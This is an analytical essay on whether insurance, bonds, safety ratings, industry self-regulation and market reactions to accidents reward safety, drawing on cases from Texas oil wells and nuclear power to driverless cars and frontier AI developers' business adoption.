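Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. In a shorter version published by the Cato Institute, they point out that an insurer, unlike a government agency, loses money when it misjudges a risk. Insurers see claims from many customers, so they may know better than any one customer which precautions are worth buying. They can also offer a discount for a precaution and let each customer decide, whereas a regulator would usually require it of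 everyone. For example, American car insurers often took 20% off the premium for a device that helps recover stolen cars.

Insurers can gain by reducing risks, even though those risks create demand for their product. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps whatever it saves by preventing a loss. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can also require it, lower its prices and win customers from its rivals.

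Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors whose criticisms Trout discusses, doubt that insurers often make the world safer than it would be without insurance. They think most of insurers' tools only limit the extra losses that insurance itself creates. A deductible, for instance, simply reduces how much insurance a firm has. Competition can also discourage prevention. If one insurer spends money making a factory safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer the factory a lower premium.

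Liability insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid blame. Trout cites research which found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on how not to get sued. But some insurers do change behaviour. American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving were safer than others to begin with, and then became 30% safer.

Much of the disagreement is about what a firm would have done without insurance. If the firm would have had to pay for its accidents in full, premiums that matched its risk perfectly would only preserve its incentive to take care, and less accurate premiums would weaken it. A judgment-proof firm, which can't pay for all the harm it might cause, has so little incentive without insurance that compulsory coverage could make it more careful even if the insurer measured risk badly.

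Trout's framework, which he developed to assess insurance for AI developers, starts from the same point. Insurance can reduce harm only where something already makes firms too careless, such as an inability to pay or overconfidence about rare disasters. It is then more likely to succeed if:

- the customers are few and large, so that inspecting each one is worth the expense
- the insurer specialises in the industry, or is a mutual, meaning that its customers own it
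- the law makes firms pay for harm whether or not they were at fault, which leaves less to gain from clever lawyers
- the harm appears soon, unlike asbestos disease, which can take decades to develop and may outlast the firm that caused it.

Trout's employer insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but his conditions fit the evidence on pollution fairly well. He cites studies that found insurance helped prevent large accidents but sometimes made routine pollution worse. One, by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, looked at leaks from underground fuel tanks. Michigan had a state fund that paid to clean up leaks, however badly the owner had maintained the tank. After the state closed the fund and owners had to rely on private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20%.

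### What happened when Texas required bonds?

The best evidence that financial guarantees can change which firms survive comes from Texas. The owner of an oil or gas well has to plug it once it stops producing, to keep it from polluting groundwater. A small producer could escape this cost by going bankrupt and leaving the state to plug the orphan well.

In 2001 Texas passed a law that required every producer to post a bond or a similar guarantee. With a bond, the producer pays a premium to an outside company, which promises to pay the state if the producer doesn't. The premium depended on the producer's safety history and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

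*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compares producers that already needed a bond with producers that didn't need one yet, in the same month and at the same oil price. This was possible because the law, from March 2002, required each producer to have a bond when it next renewed its annual licence, and the state had already assigned the renewal months.

The law raised the share of producers leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, or roughly 300 to 400 extra departures among the about 6,100 producers that came up for renewal each year. There was no similar jump in Louisiana, which had not changed its law. The table shows the share of producers that left in each March-to-February year, based on figures in Boomhower's *Online Appendix*.

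| Producers | 2001 | 2002 (law takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

The smallest fifth of producers each sold less than about $27,000 of oil and gas a year, and more than a quarter of them left when the law took effect. The largest producers hardly reacted. Departures then fell below their earlier level, so the law seems to have removed many weak firms at once.

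Most oil production continued under the law. The smaller four fifths of producers cut their output by about 5% when they became subject to it. Many also gave up leases, which are rights to extract oil or gas from a piece of land. Among the smallest three fifths of producers, 15.6% of leases changed hands that year, compared with 9.0% in neighbouring years. The figures for their best leases were 12.8% and 3.9%. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The lost output was mainly expensive production that may have done more harm than it was worth.

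Environmental harm fell a lot. Before the law, producers that left the industry abandoned about 8 wells for every 100 leases they had operated, compared with about 2.5 afterwards. The number of newly orphaned wells fell from about 16 a month to 3, partly because fewer producers were leaving. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

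Boomhower estimates that an orphan well does about $120,000 of damage. At that figure, 13 fewer orphan wells a month would prevent about $19 million of damage a year. But $109,000 of the estimate is for polluted groundwater, and Boomhower warns that it depends on strong assumptions.

Violations fell partly through market selection, as the small producers with the worst environmental records left and their production went to firms that followed the rules. Better practices also accounted for part of the fall.

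The results for violations and blowouts are less certain than those for departures and output, because Boomhower measured the first two from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before anyone needed a bond. Producers may have started behaving better early because their records would affect their premiums, but something else that changed at the same time could also explain the improvement. Boomhower checked every other rule that the state's oil and gas regulator introduced or amended in those two years and found none likely to explain it.

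The law did not solve the problem permanently. Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). One reason is that the state set its bond amounts in the early 1990s, and plugging a well now costs $20,000 to $40,000, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. Under the traditional schedule, a producer with 99 wells could cover them with a $50,000 bond, or about $500 a well. Large companies also tend to sell wells as production declines, and after three or four sales the owner may be a small firm that can't afford to plug them.

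Utah now requires larger bonds from companies with more low-producing or at-risk wells, according to EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). This brings the bond closer to the cost of the harm a company might leave behind. If a bond stays the same while costs rise, judgment-proof firms can gradually return.

### Do insurance prices prevent injuries at work?

Workers' compensation has tied premiums to safety for much longer. Nearly every US state makes employers buy this insurance, which pays injured workers whether or not the employer was at fault. Insurers start with a rate for the type of work, then adjust it for the employer's past claims, a method called experience rating. Suppose an insurer expects a roofing company to have $100,000 in claims a year, but it has only $60,000. If the insurer gives the company's own record half the weight, the premium falls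 by 20%.

Insurers give less weight to small employers' claims records, because those records mostly reflect luck. A small firm's premium therefore can't depend much on its own claims, so the insurer has little way to reward it for being careful. Consistent with this, evidence described by the Cato Institute suggests that experience rating has improved safety especially at larger firms.

Employers can also lower their premiums by discouraging workers from making claims, so fewer claims may not mean fewer injuries. Deaths are much harder to hide, and Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that US workplace deaths would be over a fifth more common without workers' compensation.

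But Oregon's employers had this insurance too, and those with more claims still tended to survive longer. A premium can make a precaution worth buying and still be too small to determine which firms stay in business.

### Can insurers judge a disaster that hasn't happened?

Nuclear insurers had almost no claims to learn from, so they had to judge the power stations' safety themselves. After a 1957 law made cover compulsory, US insurers formed a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. Its nuclear engineers inspect reactors, and it adds a surcharge to the premium if they find problems. Trout reports that these surcharges tend to match the regulator's assessments and the industry's confidential safety ratings.

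Nuclear insurers can therefore tell better plants from worse ones without waiting for an accident. It is harder to know whether the surcharges made any plant safer, because the regulator and the industry's own inspectors were also pushing the same plants to improve.

Trout also credits the insurers with estimating the overall risk well. In 1981, researchers calculated from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once every 400 years of operation. A government study had estimated once every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

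American reactors have run for a total of roughly 4,000 years since 1981 without a meltdown, whereas the insurers' figure implies there should have been about ten. Plants may have become much safer after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, or insurers may have added a large margin because they were unsure of the risk.

The insurers also bear only part of a disaster's cost. Adjusted for inflation, the most that American Nuclear Insurers will pay has barely increased since 1957. The insurers don't pay for damage above that limit, so it gives them no reason to demand more safety.

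### Why has cyber insurance done less?

Cyber insurance shows that insurers can make money without doing much to improve safety. In 2017, a year with two of the most destructive cyberattacks in history, US cyber insurers paid out only 32% of what they collected in premiums. The CrowdStrike outage in 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, but early reports suggested that premiums did not rise much.

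Cyber insurers find it difficult to reward careful customers because they can't easily tell which ones are safer. An insurer can make a profit without knowing this, as long as it gets the average risk right. According to research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that Trout cites, insurers rely heavily on facts that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry. A hospital that improves its security may therefore see little change in its premium.

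Past claims don't help cyber insurers much in predicting the next attack, because attackers keep changing their methods, and insurers have only recently begun to pool their data. Most policies also have low limits or exclude catastrophes, so insurers have less reason to study the largest risks. Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers can even make matters worse after a breach by hiring lawyers who keep damaging findings secret.

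Insurers have some influence through the conditions they set for coverage. Many refuse to cover a company unless it requires staff to log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. But these policies mostly cover companies that use software, so they put little direct pressure on the companies that make it.

### Did restaurant grades make diners safer?

A rating can reach customers directly. Before 1998, health inspectors in Los Angeles County visited restaurants about twice a year and gave each a score out of 100, taking off five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. They did not fine restaurants for these violations, and few diners knew the scores. In 1998 the county introduced window cards showing each restaurant's grade.

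*The Effects of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that after restaurants began posting hygiene grade cards, inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Revenue rose by about 6% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. The paper also estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%, which made the policy a famous example of how information can improve safety.

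The fall in hospital admissions may have had another cause. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state in the years before the cards. Admissions then fell sharply across Southern California in 1998. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to neighbouring counties and found the same benefit, although none of those counties had changed its grading at the time. A few outbreaks caused most of the admissions, so under this method the end of an outbreak could easily look like the effect of a policy.

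Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline in Los Angeles was still clear relative to central and northern California, but agreed that it was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. The cards might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too, perhaps because restaurant chains operate across county lines. But the end of the salmonella outbreak would produce the same pattern and is the simpler explanation.

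Ho and colleagues also found that more reliable methods would miss even a fairly large benefit in these data, so the cards may still have prevented some illness. The case remains good evidence that customers and restaurants respond to grades, but only weak evidence that the grades reduced hospital admissions.

### Did crash tests change cars?

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect the people inside. In 2012 it added a test in which just the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only 3 of the first 11 models tested earned one of the top two grades. Manufacturers then redesigned many of their cars to do better.

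Some carmakers did little more than the test required. The institute had tested only the driver's side, so in 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top grade. Only one performed as well on that side. The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017.

Better ratings seem to go with fewer deaths. The institute estimates that in a frontal crash, a driver is 46% less likely to die in a car that got the top grade in the institute's older frontal test than in one that got the bottom grade. Cautious drivers may choose safer cars, which could account for some of the difference.

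The effect on sales is less clear. Ben-Shahar and Logue say the ratings help people choose safer cars but give no sales figures. Manufacturers may have improved their designs because they feared losing customers, whether or not many customers would have left.

### What does a useful rating need?

A rating needs frequent data, and accidents are often too rare to provide it. Restaurant inspectors check kitchens twice a year instead of waiting for people to fall ill, and the crash-test institute crashes cars itself. Both measure something that comes before the harm, so they also need evidence that a better grade leads to less harm. There is more of this evidence for crash ratings than for restaurant grades.

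Grades also have to mean the same thing for every company. Every car in a crash test hits the same barrier at the same speed, but restaurant inspectors use their own judgment. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) reports that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

A safety rating depends partly on who pays for it. Car insurers lose money when people get hurt, so the institute they fund has little reason to rate a car too generously. A software company that pays for its own security evaluation can look for a lenient evaluator. Even an independent rating won't be enough to prevent accidents if it measures the wrong thing. Outside auditors certified the chemical companies in Responsible Care, but the certification had no significant effect on accidents.

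Finally, the people who see the rating must have a reason to act on it. Diners and drivers use ratings to protect themselves, but a power station that buys coal has no such reason to care about a mine's safety grade. Even a good crash rating covers only the people inside the car, and a heavy SUV can protect them well while doing more damage to whoever it hits. Ben-Shahar and Logue note that liability insurance can correct for this in theory, because insurers that pay for injuries to other people have reason to charge more for the vehicles that cause them.

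## When does one major accident change which firms win?

After a major accident, some firms lose nearly everything, while others are soon larger than before. The table compares eight accidents and security failures described earlier.

| Firm | Victims | Business exposed | Who imposed most of the loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValuJet | Passengers and crew | All of it | Regulator | Grounded for three months, then changed its name |
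| DigiNotar | Users of websites it certified | Nearly all | Browser makers | Bankrupt within weeks |
| Boeing | Passengers and crew | Its newest 737 | Regulators | Sold fewer aircraft but kept winning orders |
| CrowdStrike | Customers | Nearly all | Customers, mildly | Larger than before |
| Merck | Patients | 11% of sales | Merck's own withdrawal of the drug, then courts | Shares recovered in about three years |
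| Vale | Mostly workers | About a fifth of output | Courts and regulators | Still independent |
| Massey | Workers | One mine of many | Investors, then prosecutors | Sold to a rival for more than its value before the accident |
| Union Carbide | Neighbours | One foreign plant | Investors, then a small court settlement | Shrank after a takeover fight |

### What decides whether a firm survives?

A firm with several businesses can survive losing one of them. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 a year, costs of 60 that continue when work stops, costs of 36 that stop with the work, and 15 in cash. If an accident closes the whole firm, the firm loses 5 a month and runs out of cash in three months. If the accident closes only a tenth of it, the firm loses 2.4 a year and its cash lasts more than six years. Large firms can also borrow more easily. Boeing raised $25 billion in one bond sale in 2020,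 before regulators let the 737 MAX fly again.

CrowdStrike recovered even though it sold little except Falcon. Its customers had no easy replacement, while DigiNotar's customers could buy certificates elsewhere the same day. Whether customers have substitutes seems to matter more for the product's survival than for the firm's. Patients could take other painkillers, so Vioxx never came back, but Merck had plenty of other medicines to sell.

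An accident costs a firm more when the firm is clearly at fault. *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility* found that chemical companies' shares fell most when an accident involved a safety violation. But fault doesn't necessarily determine which firms survive. Massey's shareholders came out ahead despite its record of violations, and Vale survived a second dam collapse.

The firms that lost the most business usually lost it because regulators or browser makers had the power to stop them from selling, whereas CrowdStrike was free to keep selling Falcon.

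Eight famous cases are too few to measure how much each of these factors matters. They suggest that a firm is in most danger when somebody can halt all of its business at once and its customers can go elsewhere. Both ValuJet and DigiNotar were in that position. ValuJet survived because the regulator let it fly again, while DigiNotar failed because browser makers never went back to trusting its certificates.

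### Why do rivals suffer too?

Firms in an industry can share a reputation, so one firm's accident can also hurt its rivals. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993) explains how a group can come to share a reputation even if everyone judging it is rational.

In Tirole's model, outsiders only sometimes find out when a member of a group has cheated, so they judge each member partly by that member's own record and partly by how the group has behaved. They would have no need to consider the group if they could see every record perfectly. But members have a reason to protect the group's reputation only if outsiders can see some records.

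Suppose outsiders discover half of all cheats. If 10% of a group has cheated, a member with no known offence has about a 5% chance of having cheated. If 80% has cheated, the chance is 67%. A clean record is much weaker evidence of honesty in the second group, so new members have less reason to keep one.

When members of a group share a reputation, a bad one can last. After a brief burst of cheating, the people who took part have less reputation to lose, so they keep cheating. Newcomers face suspicion because of what earlier members did, and many decide they won't benefit from honesty either. A short crackdown won't restore trust, because it takes a long run of honest behaviour to change outsiders' minds. Tirole's main example was corruption, but other researchers have applied the idea to industries.

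In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured shared reputation among 735 companies with chemical operations in the US by tracking how other companies' shares moved in the five days after an accident. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their value. The loss rose to about 1.1% after Bhopal, then became negligible after the industry launched Responsible Care.

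When nobody died, the company that had the accident lost about 1.4% of its value on average. If one of ten equally valued companies in the same branch of the industry had such an accident in the years after Bhopal, the other nine would lose 1.1% each and together bear nearly nine tenths of the total loss. Companies therefore have good reason to police one another, but each would prefer to let the others pay for it.

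Responsible Care seems to have protected the industry's reputation by making accidents less alarming. Members ran thousands of plant tours and kept local officials informed, so people learned less that was new from an accident. After the programme began, accidents at member companies did less damage to other firms. Members got no more protection from other firms' accidents than non-members did.

Other changes in the 1990s could have contributed, although Barnett and King found no sign that the effect of Bhopal had simply faded with time. If the programme did work this way, it may have weakened one incentive for safety, because companies that no longer suffer from a rival's accidents have less reason to make that rival improve.

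### What did Three Mile Island change?

In March 1979, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The accident released little radiation and killed no one. The owner, General Public Utilities, stopped paying dividends, and regulators kept the plant's other reactor, which was undamaged, shut until 1985. The company remained independent until 2001.

The accident cost the rest of the industry a great deal. Barnett and King cite research showing that electric utilities' shares generally fell. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission temporarily shut other reactors of the same make and demanded expensive changes across the industry. It didn't approve construction of another reactor until 2012. The accident explains only part of that gap, because orders were already falling as electricity demand grew more slowly and borrowing was expensive.

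Operators realised that each was, in the words of one industry leader, a "hostage of each other licensee". Trout gives the example of General Public Utilities' lawsuit against the reactor's manufacturer. When the case began to reveal damaging facts about both companies, other nuclear operators pressed them to settle.

In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. Every two years it sends about 20 people to each site, many of them on loan from other operators. They spend two weeks checking equipment and watching how people work, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

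The institute's president reveals the grades once a year in a private meeting with only the companies' chief executives. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why on the spot. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes the chairman of a large power company who always knew what was happening at its nuclear plant but knew less about its coal plants.

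Operators also pay less to insure plants with good grades against damage. The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual that the operators own, and it requires its customers to belong to the institute.

The institute did not have this authority from the start. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research centre, some members challenged it during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that strengthened it. Its best-known success came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where its inspectors reported serious problems from 1984, including staff sleeping on the job. The government regulator shut the plant in 1987. A panel assembled by the institute then condemned the owner's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

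Trout notes that from 1975 the law made every operator help pay for a large accident at any other operator's plant. This gave each operator a financial stake in the others' safety, but they didn't set up an inspection body until after Three Mile Island. They only had to pay after a disaster, and none had happened before then.

Reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and over 90% by the late 2000s. Emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation fell too. The institute's effect is hard to separate from those of stricter government rules and operators' growing experience. In ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), the institute's own representative gives the power companies most of the credit. Critics also point out that the industry pays for the inspections and keeps the results secret.

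Other industries may find the institute hard to copy. Nuclear operators were few, used similar designs and mostly didn't compete for the same customers, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. Oil companies considered a similar body after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, but they have more trade secrets to protect. They placed their safety centre within their main lobbying group, against the advice of a presidential commission. Trout thinks AI developers share a reputation much as nuclear operators do, but he says their joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, has a very long way to go before it could play the institute's role.

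### What happened to Uber, Cruise and Waymo?

Driverless cars are the closest AI case, because they have already had serious accidents and the companies involved have had very different fates.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept changing how it classified her. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the operator in this car was looking at a phone. Federal investigators mainly blamed the operator, but they also criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

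Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, and Uber closed its operation there. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December. Toyota, SoftBank and a car-parts maker still invested $1 billion in Uber's driverless-vehicle unit in 2019, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. In December 2020 Uber handed the unit to Aurora, another driverless-vehicle company, in a deal that valued the unit at about $4 billion, and invested $400 million in Aurora.

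Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, fell much faster. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

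California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had not told it about the dragging and had shown only the video up to the car's first stop. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered and staff hadn't pointed out the dragging. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

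On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and within days Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. Losing the permits was a far larger penalty than its state and federal fines, which came to about $2 million. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company, and said that expanding would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market.

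Waymo kept its permits and grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in spring 2024 to more than 400,000 in early 2026, when investors valued it at $126 billion. Waymo's researchers found that its cars, over 57 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025, had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The study provides weaker evidence about deaths, because US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which would average fewer than one over the distance studied.

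Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company updated their software in November 2025. A year later the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began examining whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing, however, reported no collisions.

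In November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways in every city, its second freeway halt in California that year.

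Waymo also issued two recalls, one over how its vehicles handle closed freeway lanes and the other over how they handle intersections where police direct traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says the recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, though another report gives 3,871. Waymo was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem when it announced the recalls, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

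### Did safety culture decide the winner?

What happened to Uber, Cruise and Waymo fits the idea that the market rewards a strong safety culture. Investigators found a poor safety culture at Uber and an attitude at Cruise that made its accident much more damaging. But they examined those two companies only because something had gone badly wrong. Nobody has published a similar investigation of Waymo, so its culture can only be inferred from its safety record.

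Money may matter as much as a major accident. Alphabet has supported Waymo since it began as a Google project in 2009. Uber's self-driving unit was losing about $500 million a year, and Uber gave it up during the pandemic, when far fewer people were taking rides and the company was trying to become profitable. Argo AI had no notorious accident, but Ford and Volkswagen closed it in 2022 because they no longer wanted to pay for it.

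GM and Uber both had other businesses that protected the parent companies but not their driverless units. A company that makes its money elsewhere can close a troubled unit without much risk to itself. Uber now offers Waymo rides through its app in some cities.

Waymo also had better technology. Shortly before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars were struggling to go 13 miles in Arizona without a human taking over, according to documents obtained by the New York Times. Waymo reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles in California. The companies counted these interventions differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

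Safety is especially hard to separate from technology in driverless cars, because avoiding crashes is a large part of what they are for. Better pedestrian recognition, for example, improves both the product and its safety. Precautions that slow a company down without improving its product are a better sign of its priorities. One example is keeping two people in each test car, which Uber had stopped doing.

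Licensing is the clearest reason for Cruise's sudden fall. The accident victim was not a passenger, and the suspension stopped Cruise's driverless service at once, regardless of what its passengers thought. The suspension probably didn't end Cruise by itself, since GM kept funding it for another year, but it left Cruise with high costs and no driverless service while Waymo was expanding.

The permit system also limited the damage to Cruise's rival, Waymo. California suspended only Cruise's permits, and in March 2024 it let Waymo expand to Los Angeles. A regulator that can tell companies apart weakens the shared reputation in Tirole's model, though the public may be less able to make that distinction. In surveys by the motoring organisation AAA, the share of US drivers afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% soon after the Tempe crash.

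### Why is fault easier to see on a public road?

A driverless car's accident happens at a known place and time, usually with witnesses, and the car's cameras record it. The victim knows what hit them, and the company has to report the crash. Investigators can compare the car's behaviour with what a reasonable human driver would have done. Even so, the DMV learned of the dragging in San Francisco only because another government agency mentioned it.

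When a company needs a permit to operate, officials can withhold it as soon as they find a fault, or restrict only part of what it allows. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the DMV changed Waymo's permits for public service and driverless testing to bar it from freeways, but still let it use ordinary streets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo fixes the problems, so Waymo loses business each week it delays.

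Harm from most uses of AI is harder to trace to the company that developed the model. If a criminal uses an AI model to write a convincing scam, the victim sees only the message and usually can't tell which model wrote it, or whether a person did. The developer may have the only record of the conversation, or no record at all if the criminal ran the model on a private computer. Even when investigators identify the model, they have to decide how to divide the blame between the developer and the criminal. In most places, the developer didn't need a permit to release the model, so officials can't respond by suspending one.

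## Do customers and investors reward safety at frontier AI companies?

Few AI developers need a permit, and victims can seldom trace harm back to a model. Any reward for safety must therefore come mostly from people who choose to deal with a developer, such as customers, investors and staff. The main test is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and markets itself on safety. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. If customers pay for safety, Anthropic should gain more ground on less careful rivals than the quality of its models would explain.

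### How fast has Anthropic grown?

The best public figures come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to over 70,000 US businesses. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, publishes the share of these businesses that pay each AI developer. The table combines his monthly updates through *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which covers October.

| 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic's monthly gain, in points | OpenAI |
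|---|---|---|---|
| February | 24.4% | 4.9 | About 35% |
| March | 30.6% | 6.3 | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 3.8 | 32.3% |
| May | 41% | 2.5 | 39.5% |
| June | 42.4% | 1.4 | 39.5% |
| July | Almost 44% | About 1.5 | Almost 40% |
| October | 44.8% | 1.1 | 40.6% |

Ramp's figures up to April are inconsistent with its later ones. Ramp first published 34.4% for April, but a gain of 2.5 points to reach 41% in May implies 38.5%. Ramp probably changed its method or revised its data, so the monthly gains are safer to compare than the levels.

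OpenAI regained some ground from the summer, more in spending than in number of customers. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, reported the shift in August. In October, businesses' spending on OpenAI's models grew by 2.1% and their spending on Anthropic's by 0.5%, although Anthropic still had more paying customers.

Ramp's sample leans towards technology companies and excludes large enterprises that manage their spending through providers such as American Express, according to the Ukrainian article *OpenAI outpaces Anthropic among business users* (Sizov, 2026). The sample also leaves out consumers, among whom OpenAI has a large lead. Google's share looks small partly because Gemini comes bundled with the office software that many businesses already buy from Google.

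The index also counts the businesses that pay, not how much they spend, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out. This matters because 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers, and ten of them provide 80% of its revenue in equal amounts. If it gains 50 small customers and loses three of the ten large ones, its customer count rises by about 5% but its revenue falls by about 23%.

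### Why do businesses choose Anthropic?

Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has a strong reputation. A programmer can quickly see whether a model's code works, so buyers can reward coding ability directly. They mostly have to take safety on trust, because a programmer can't see how likely the model is to help a stranger commit a crime.

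Price and reliability don't explain Anthropic's rise. According to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, did the same tasks more cheaply and was easy to switch to. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* lists rising costs and a shortage of computing power among the threats to Anthropic's lead.

Fashion among early adopters may have helped Anthropic. In *What drives AI adoption?*, Kharazian reported in April that 66% of firms with venture capital funding paid Anthropic and 59% paid OpenAI. Anthropic also led in information, finance and professional services, while OpenAI led in every other sector. If safety were the main attraction, Anthropic might also have led in sectors such as health care, where a model's mistakes can injure people.

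Safety could still be part of the appeal, because some of it protects the customer. A business doesn't want an AI agent to delete its files or leak its data. A company that chooses Claude to avoid those risks is like a passenger who avoids a dangerous airline. The company may not care whether Claude is also less likely to help someone attack a third party.

Precautions that protect other people can even put customers off. Anthropic told users of Fable 5, its most powerful public model at the time, that it had to keep their data for 30 days. Sizov quotes Kharazian blaming the model's disappointing sales on its price and data-retention requirements set by regulators. If the data is kept to catch misuse, customers were avoiding a precaution that mainly benefits others. But Fable 5 was also expensive and suited to fewer tasks than an ordinary chatbot, so it's hard to say how much the retention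 rule mattered.

Evidence on what buyers say they want is limited. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in 2025 and found that companies changed models mainly to get better performance, even when keeping an older one would have saved money. The swing towards OpenAI fits this finding, since Kharazian attributed it partly to developers liking a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

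Customers who care about safety can easily switch AI developers. Among businesses that pay OpenAI or Anthropic, 52% pay both, and 43% of Anthropic's customers switched from another vendor, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). CrowdStrike's customers may have stayed after the 2024 outage because leaving was difficult. That explanation is much weaker for AI developers' customers, so if they don't react to bad news about a developer's safety, they probably don't know about it or don't mind much.

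### Did the Pentagon's blacklisting help?

Two disputes with the US government offer rough natural experiments. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the government said it could accept no restrictions. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety*). In March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

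The designation could have done Anthropic enormous damage. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* said it would be "a death blow" if the Pentagon barred Anthropic from working with any company that does business with the military, since those companies include Amazon. But major partners and business customers said they were keeping their contracts, according to Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* (2026).

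Kharazian thinks the dispute helped Anthropic. He told TechCrunch that Anthropic's best month for business adoption was the month of the designation (*Anthropic’s latest feud with the Trump admin may actually help it*, 2026). The 6.3-point gain that Ramp measured in March was indeed a record.

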